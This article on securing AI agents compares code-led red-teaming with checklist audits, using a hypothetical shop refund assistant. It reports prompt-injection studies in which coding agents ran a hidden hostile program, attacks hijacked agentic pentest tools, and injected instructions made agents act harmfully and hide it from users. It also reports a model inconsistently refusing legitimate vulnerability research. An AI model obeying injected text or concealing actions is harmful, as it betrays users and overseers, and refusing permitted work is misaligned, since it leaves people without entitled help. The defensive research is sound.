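The AI Now Institute demonstrated the danger in 2026 with an attack called Friendly Fire. Its researchers added misleading files to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran a hostile program hidden among the files, which gave the attacker control of a process on the tester's machine. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5.

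The researchers used standard installations without plugins. They ran Claude Code in "auto mode" and Codex in "auto-review", where an AI model approves actions it classifies as safe so the user doesn't have to. In some runs, the model detected that the added files didn't belong to the library or didn't match each other, but ran the program anyway.

AI Now reports that the attack worked repeatedly but doesn't give a success rate. Its researchers didn't try to break out of a sandbox, so they haven't shown that this attack would defeat one, but they cite earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox as a reason not to rely on it completely. The attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, but the researchers told the companies about it anyway.

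AI Now advises organisations with safety-critical systems not to let an AI agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also doubts that human approval would solve the problem, because people who see many requests tend to stop checking them. Following this advice would prevent the attack, but it would also remove much of a testing agent's value. Cloudflare's search agents, for example, improved most when they got a sandbox for running code.

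### Twelve testing tools under attack

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (June 2026), Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues instead assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and they try to limit the damage. They report on 12 popular open-source tools that use AI agents to attack other systems, including PentestGPT, PentAGI, CAI and STRIX. They kept the default settings but switched on any optional sandbox or safeguard. The attacker controlled only the system that the tool was testing.

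From that position, the attacker could run commands in the working environment of all 12 tools. In 11, the attacker could also get secrets, such as keys for the model or records of earlier tests. In 10, the attacker could reach the tester's own computer from the working environment, although three of these had no sandbox.

Seven of the tools had rules against dangerous commands or forbidden targets. The attacker could get around all of them because they covered only actions the model requested, not commands the attacker ran directly.

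The researchers work at Cracken, which sells its own AI security-testing product, so they have a commercial interest in showing weaknesses in free alternatives. Their results are also specific to the versions they tested. Still, many of the weaknesses came from basic design choices, such as keeping the model's key in the same container where the agent runs commands.

Testers can best protect themselves by isolating the testing agent as strictly as the copy of the refund assistant. Pasquini and colleagues also recommend separating the part of the tool that runs commands from the part that holds keys and earlier findings, with no shared folders between them. Testers should treat everything the agent produces as untrusted, because a script it saves could attack the computer of whoever opens it. False notes may remain in the agent's long-term memory even after a reset, which is an unsolved problem.

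The shop's own code is unlikely to contain attacks on the testers, but the outside libraries it uses might. The testers' own attack emails are also a risk. An AI judge that reads the trace of a successful run also reads email 7, which might steer the judge as it steered the refund assistant. The testers can reduce this risk by giving the judge no tools and checking its verdicts against the canaries.

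### Testing agents that refuse to help

A testing agent may refuse legitimate work because it resembles a real attack. In an earlier post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Cloudflare reports that the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed to examine the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, the model found and confirmed several memory flaws but refused to write a demonstration attack. According to SecurityBrief, Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are too inconsistent to be a dependable safety boundary.

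Refusals also make test results harder to interpret. Suppose the testers ask for 40 attack emails and the testing agent refuses to write ten of them. If six of the other 30 work, the success rate is 20%, but it appears to be 15% if the software records the refusals as failed attacks. The missing emails may also be the most important ones, because a model is probably more likely to refuse an attack that looks more harmful.

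Testers should therefore record a refusal as a test that didn't take place. The software has to read the agent's response to do this, since a refusal can look like a completed task. Cloudflare had a similar problem because model providers sometimes returned error messages as ordinary text, which made a failed search look successful.

The testers can state in the prompt that the shop has authorised the work, but they shouldn't disguise the task to get past a refusal, because that could break the provider's terms. If the agent still refuses, they can use another model whose provider permits the work. Cloudflare designed its system so that it could change models easily, and found that different models turned up different flaws in the same code. A short attack, such as an email to the refund assistant, is often quickest to write by hand.

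## How code-led red-teaming compares with checklist audits

The shop has paid for code reading, a disposable copy of its assistant and hundreds of test runs. A checklist audit would have cost much less. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what checklists leave out and how much attackers gain by adapting to a particular agent.

### What the lists contain

An item on a published list may be a threat to consider, a control the owner should have, or a ready-made attack to run, and the document's title doesn't always make clear which.

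OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of threats, on 9 December with contributions from more than 100 specialists, and describes it as a starting point for reducing risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident for six of the ten threats. For memory poisoning, the incident is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. The list is therefore a good guide to what has already gone wrong elsewhere, but an assessor still has to decide how to test for each threat.

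The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, also covers threats but adds test requirements, practical steps and example prompts. Its twelve categories, listed in the online summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, include memory manipulation, exhaustion of computing resources, and actions that nobody can trace. The guide leaves out threat modelling, so its users must work out for themselves who might attack.

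The Cloud Security Alliance's later report, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), describes the guide's tests as customisable. A team that adapts them to what it learns about the agent is red-teaming, while a team that runs the example prompts unchanged and ticks off the twelve categories is doing a checklist audit.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its controls cover things like responsibilities and risk assessment, so a company could meet many of them without anyone attacking its agent. In *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview, a co-founder and an auditor of a newer standard say their work connects such governance frameworks with technical testing.

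The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched that newer standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. It applies to AI agents and covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The Cloud Security Alliance lists access controls, monitoring and adversarial testing under security. BSI, which audits companies' controls for the certificate, says the scheme combines structured audits with adversarial testing. A buyer who receives such a certificate should still ask whether the testers adapted their attacks and whether they saw the code.

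Fixed attack suites contain the test cases themselves. AgentDojo, a research benchmark, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a promotional page for a commercial suite, advertises 209 tests and 100% coverage of AIUC-1's security requirements. A requirement is covered if some test relates to it, so full coverage doesn't mean the tests find every flaw.

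The refund assistant keeps one file of notes for all customers, and each list would lead an assessor to treat that file differently:

| List | Kind of item | What an assessor might do about the notes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 | Threats | Consider whether a customer could plant text in them |
| The Alliance's guide | Threats with test procedures | Plant text in one session and look for it in the next |
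| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on the organisation | Confirm that someone is responsible for the risks of storing them |
| AIUC-1 | Controls with adversarial tests | Check the safeguards against data leaks and review the test results |
| AgentDojo | Test cases | Run the stored attacks, none of which involves this file |

### A checklist for the refund assistant

Suppose an auditor turns OWASP's ten threats into ten questions and spends a day answering them from the shop's settings, documents and staff.

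| Threat | The auditor's question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Does the scaffold label all outside text? | Fail: emails have a label but stored notes don't |
| Tool misuse | Do expensive actions need a person's approval? | Pass: refunds above 100 euros do |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Do the agent's accounts allow only what it needs? | Fail: the payment key works for any amount |
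| Supply chain | Does the shop keep its software libraries up to date? | Fail: the library that opens attachments is two years old |
| Unexpected code execution | Does the design prevent the agent from running programs? | Pass: it has no tool for this |
| Memory poisoning | Does the memory keep customers apart? | Fail: all customers share one file |
| Insecure messages between agents | Do agents verify each other's messages? | Not applicable |
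| Cascading failures | Can staff switch the assistant off quickly? | Fail: only one developer can |
| Exploitation of human trust | Do staff see the customer's own email before they approve a refund? | Pass |
| Rogue agents | Does anyone review the record of tool calls? | Fail: nobody does |

After one day, the shop has six problems to fix. The red team had already noticed the unlabelled notes, the payment key and the shared file, but only after reading much of the code. It might never have reported the old library, the missing off switch or the unread records, because it was imitating a dishonest customer and its hypotheses were about refunds, orders and notes. The missing off switch doesn't let anyone in, but it would let a successful attack do much more damage.

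The audit misses the red team's two most important hypotheses. The auditor passes the agent on tool misuse because large refunds do go to staff, but a customer who requests 90 euros twice never triggers that rule. The leak of other customers' orders belongs under identity, but the auditor asked about the agent's accounts, not the person sending the email. An auditor with web security experience might well have asked about the sender, since missing ownership checks are common in ordinary web applications. The result of a checklist audit therefore also depends on the auditor, at least when the list contains only headings.

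A failed checklist item can also be hard to rank by severity. The auditor knows that customers share a notes file but would need a test to find out what an attacker could do with it.

Sending the assistant thousands of ready-made prompts might also fail to reveal that the shop's permission check keeps no running total of refunds. The Alliance's 2026 report describes this limitation in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating attack conversations with a model. PyRIT doesn't represent an agent's permissions or tools, so a test of whether an agent keeps temporary administrator rights shows only how the model responds to prompts about those rights.

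### What attackers gain by adapting

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares fixed and adapted attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo, the agent receives a legitimate task, and the material it reads contains hidden instructions for a harmful one.

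The strongest existing attack that CAISI tried succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workplace tasks that the red-teamers had held back. An auditor who had run only the old attacks would have described this agent as fairly secure.

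CAISI also repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when at least one success in 25 attempts was enough. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommends looking at the results for each task, partly because stealing a user's files does much more harm than sending an innocent email.

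*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Prompt injection in AgentDojo was tested mainly with an automated search, with a single fixed attack template for comparison. In the search, one model wrote attacks, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the first model then revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The template never worked against an agent using GPT-5 Mini, whether the agent had no defence or any one of seven, so the fixed test would have given all eight versions a perfect score. The search succeeded in 47%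 to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

These results also show why an auditor shouldn't stop after confirming that a control exists. For example, AIUC-1 includes a requirement for input filtering. When Nasr and colleagues put a filter from the company Protect AI in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search still succeeded in 90% of cases. The filter also reduced the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 74% to 39%. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but an auditor who only confirms that a filter is present learns little about the agent's security or usefulness.

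Nasr and colleagues then held a competition with more than 500 participants, who didn't know about the defences. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the search, which might do better with several independent runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

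*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, larger competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan organised the competition with AI developers and government institutes. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user.

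Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. The researchers had also asked companies to switch off separate safety filters. Real attackers may know less, but they can continue over several turns, which the competition didn't allow.

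Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran this fixed set against all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than the competition's, but they don't show that fixed attacks work better, because every attack in the set had already succeeded at least once, while the competition's rates include all the failures.

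The rerun is better evidence of how much a fixed suite depends on where its attacks came from. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers also published 95 attacks that had all beaten Qwen and failed against every closed model. A company that used this set as a checklist for one of those closed models should expect every attack to fail, and would learn almost nothing from the result.

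| Comparison | What differed | What the comparison can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: old and new attacks on one model | Whether people had written the attacks for that model | Adaptation from the red-teamers' skill and time |
| Nasr and colleagues: fixed template and automated search | Whether the attack changed in response to results | Adaptation from the number of attempts |
| Nasr and colleagues: people and automated search | Who or what wrote the attacks | Human skill from the number of people taking part |
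| Dziemian and colleagues: competition results for 13 models | The model under attack | The model's resistance from differences in participants' effort |

### Whether reading the code helps

None of these comparisons varied access to the agent's source code. No published experiment seems to have given equally skilled testers the same amount of time and let only half of them read the code. The Comet audit and *Agents of Chaos* are useful records of what adaptive testers found, but neither had a comparison group.

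The closest evidence comes from attacks by Nasr and colleagues on a defence called MELON. MELON runs an agent twice, once on the user's real task and once on a harmless substitute. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of hidden instructions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the fixed template succeeded in 23% of cases. The automated search succeeded in 76% without any information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when given full details of MELON's paper and implementation. It used those details to write attacks that behaved differently in the two runs.

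So most of the increase came before the search had any information about the design, although that information then reduced the failures from 24% to 5%. The result covers only one defence, one model and an automated attacker. The search also had both the paper and the implementation, so the code alone may have added little. Nasr and colleagues warn that the search's results vary a lot between runs.

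CAISI's results suggest that some attacks need even less knowledge of the target's software. The attacks its red-teamers developed in the simulated workplace also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. If a weakness lies mainly in how a model responds to hostile text, the details of the software around it may not matter much.

The refund assistant's order lookup is different because the missing control is in the code, where a tester can see the gap no matter how often the model refuses. Code access therefore probably helps most with permissions, memory and identity, and least with the wording of an injection. This is a judgement based on how these flaws work, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

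Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of a system's defences. This makes sense even if the size of the benefit is unknown, because the owner can usually share the code for free and a determined attacker may eventually learn much of what it contains.

### What checklists do better

A red team looks where it expects to find problems, which is efficient but can leave whole areas unexamined. Someone at the shop working through the Alliance's twelve categories would have to consider two questions that don't follow from the three hypotheses about dishonest customers: whether a flood of emails could run up a huge bill for model calls, and whether staff could reconstruct an incident from the records.

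Checklists are also better for comparing agents, because a fixed suite tests every agent with the same attacks. Results from adaptive testing depend on who attacked and what they had already learned. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, but 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard was in place. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. The difference more likely arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because attackers reused what had worked before.

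A fixed suite is also cheap to rerun after an update, because the tester needs no new ideas and the main cost is usually the model calls. By comparison, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes, not counting the work of the organisers and 464 participants. The Alliance's 2026 report argues that libraries of ready-made attacks also let less experienced testers start sooner and cover the same attacks as their colleagues.

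Outsiders can also use the result of a checklist audit. A regulator can require a control, and a buyer can ask five suppliers for the same certificate. A red-team report is harder to interpret because a short list of findings may mean that the agent is secure or that the testers were weak. Suppliers may also refuse to show buyers a report that lists flaws they haven't fixed. Speakers on the podcast about AIUC-1 add that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a financial stake in the result. They sell and audit the certificate, so their claim is a reason to examine the arrangement but not yet evidence that certified agents suffer fewer attacks.

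### Objections to red-teaming

Critics can fairly object that red-teaming results depend on the tester. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. They also identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of these families each came from a single person. Without those four people, the competition might not have produced some of its most important findings.

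The shop can reduce this dependence, though not remove it, by hiring two testers with different backgrounds and having them record what they tried. The second tester costs money. A fixed suite also depends on people, because the skill of whoever wrote the attacks limits what it can find, and the shop can't correct for this once the list is final.

Another objection is that a red team can't measure what it missed. A third of the flaws might remain, or nine tenths. Two teams that work independently can give a rough estimate. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then

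estimated total ≈ ab / c

Suppose the teams find 8 and 6 flaws, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 12. Together they have found 10, so about 2 remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team's finds don't affect the other's. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate is also very uncertain with numbers this small, but a small overlap is still a clear sign that many flaws remain.

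Checklist audits also don't show what share of an agent's flaws they found, though this is harder to notice because they produce a score. The auditor can report that the assistant passed three of nine applicable items, but this fraction has no known relation to the share of flaws found, and an agent that passed every item could still leak orders.

Findings also become outdated, though recording the conditions they depend on and retesting them reduces the problem. Gray Swan now repeats its competition for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, most recently in August, and has added a three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents in production.

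Fixed attacks can become outdated even faster, because developers can train their models to resist them. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in CAISI's test, for example, was much better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks. Lists of controls usually last longer, because advice such as "Check that an order belongs to the person asking" remains good whichever model the shop uses.

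### Using both

The shop should start with the checklist audit. The auditor's day costs little, and if the shop then updates the old library and restricts the payment key, the red team won't spend its time on problems a checklist can find. The red team should write its own hypotheses before it sees the audit, so that it doesn't confine its search to the checklist's ten headings.

Afterwards, the testers can compare their record of untested areas with the Alliance's twelve categories. If nobody has tried to exhaust the assistant's budget, they can test that or tell the shop they haven't.

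The shop should also turn the red team's findings into items for its own checklist. One item, based on the leaked orders, is that every tool that returns customer data must check who will receive it. Another, based on the split refund, is that every limit on a single payment needs a limit on the total. Someone with no experience of attacking agents can check both items in the code.

A checklist is enough when the agent has few ways to fail and a failure would do little harm. The museum chatbot is an example if it answers only from public pages and has no memory or tools. Regression tests may also be enough after a small change, such as a new greeting in the refund assistant's replies. A buyer with twenty possible suppliers can use a fixed suite to shorten the list, but should have a red team examine the chosen agent before connecting it to money or private data.

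Red-teaming alone can be enough when the owner has one specific question and nobody outside needs a certificate. For instance, the shop's developers might want to know whether someone can get around the new refund check in a prototype that still has only invented customers. A full audit of responsibilities and record-keeping would be premature at that stage.

The live refund assistant needs both a checklist audit and code-led red-teaming, because it sends money, holds home addresses and runs on code that no published list was written for. If the shop has only three days, the best plan would probably be to spend one on the checklist and two on reading the permission checks and calling them directly. That would reveal the missing running total and ownership check, though the shop still wouldn't know how often a real customer could exploit them.
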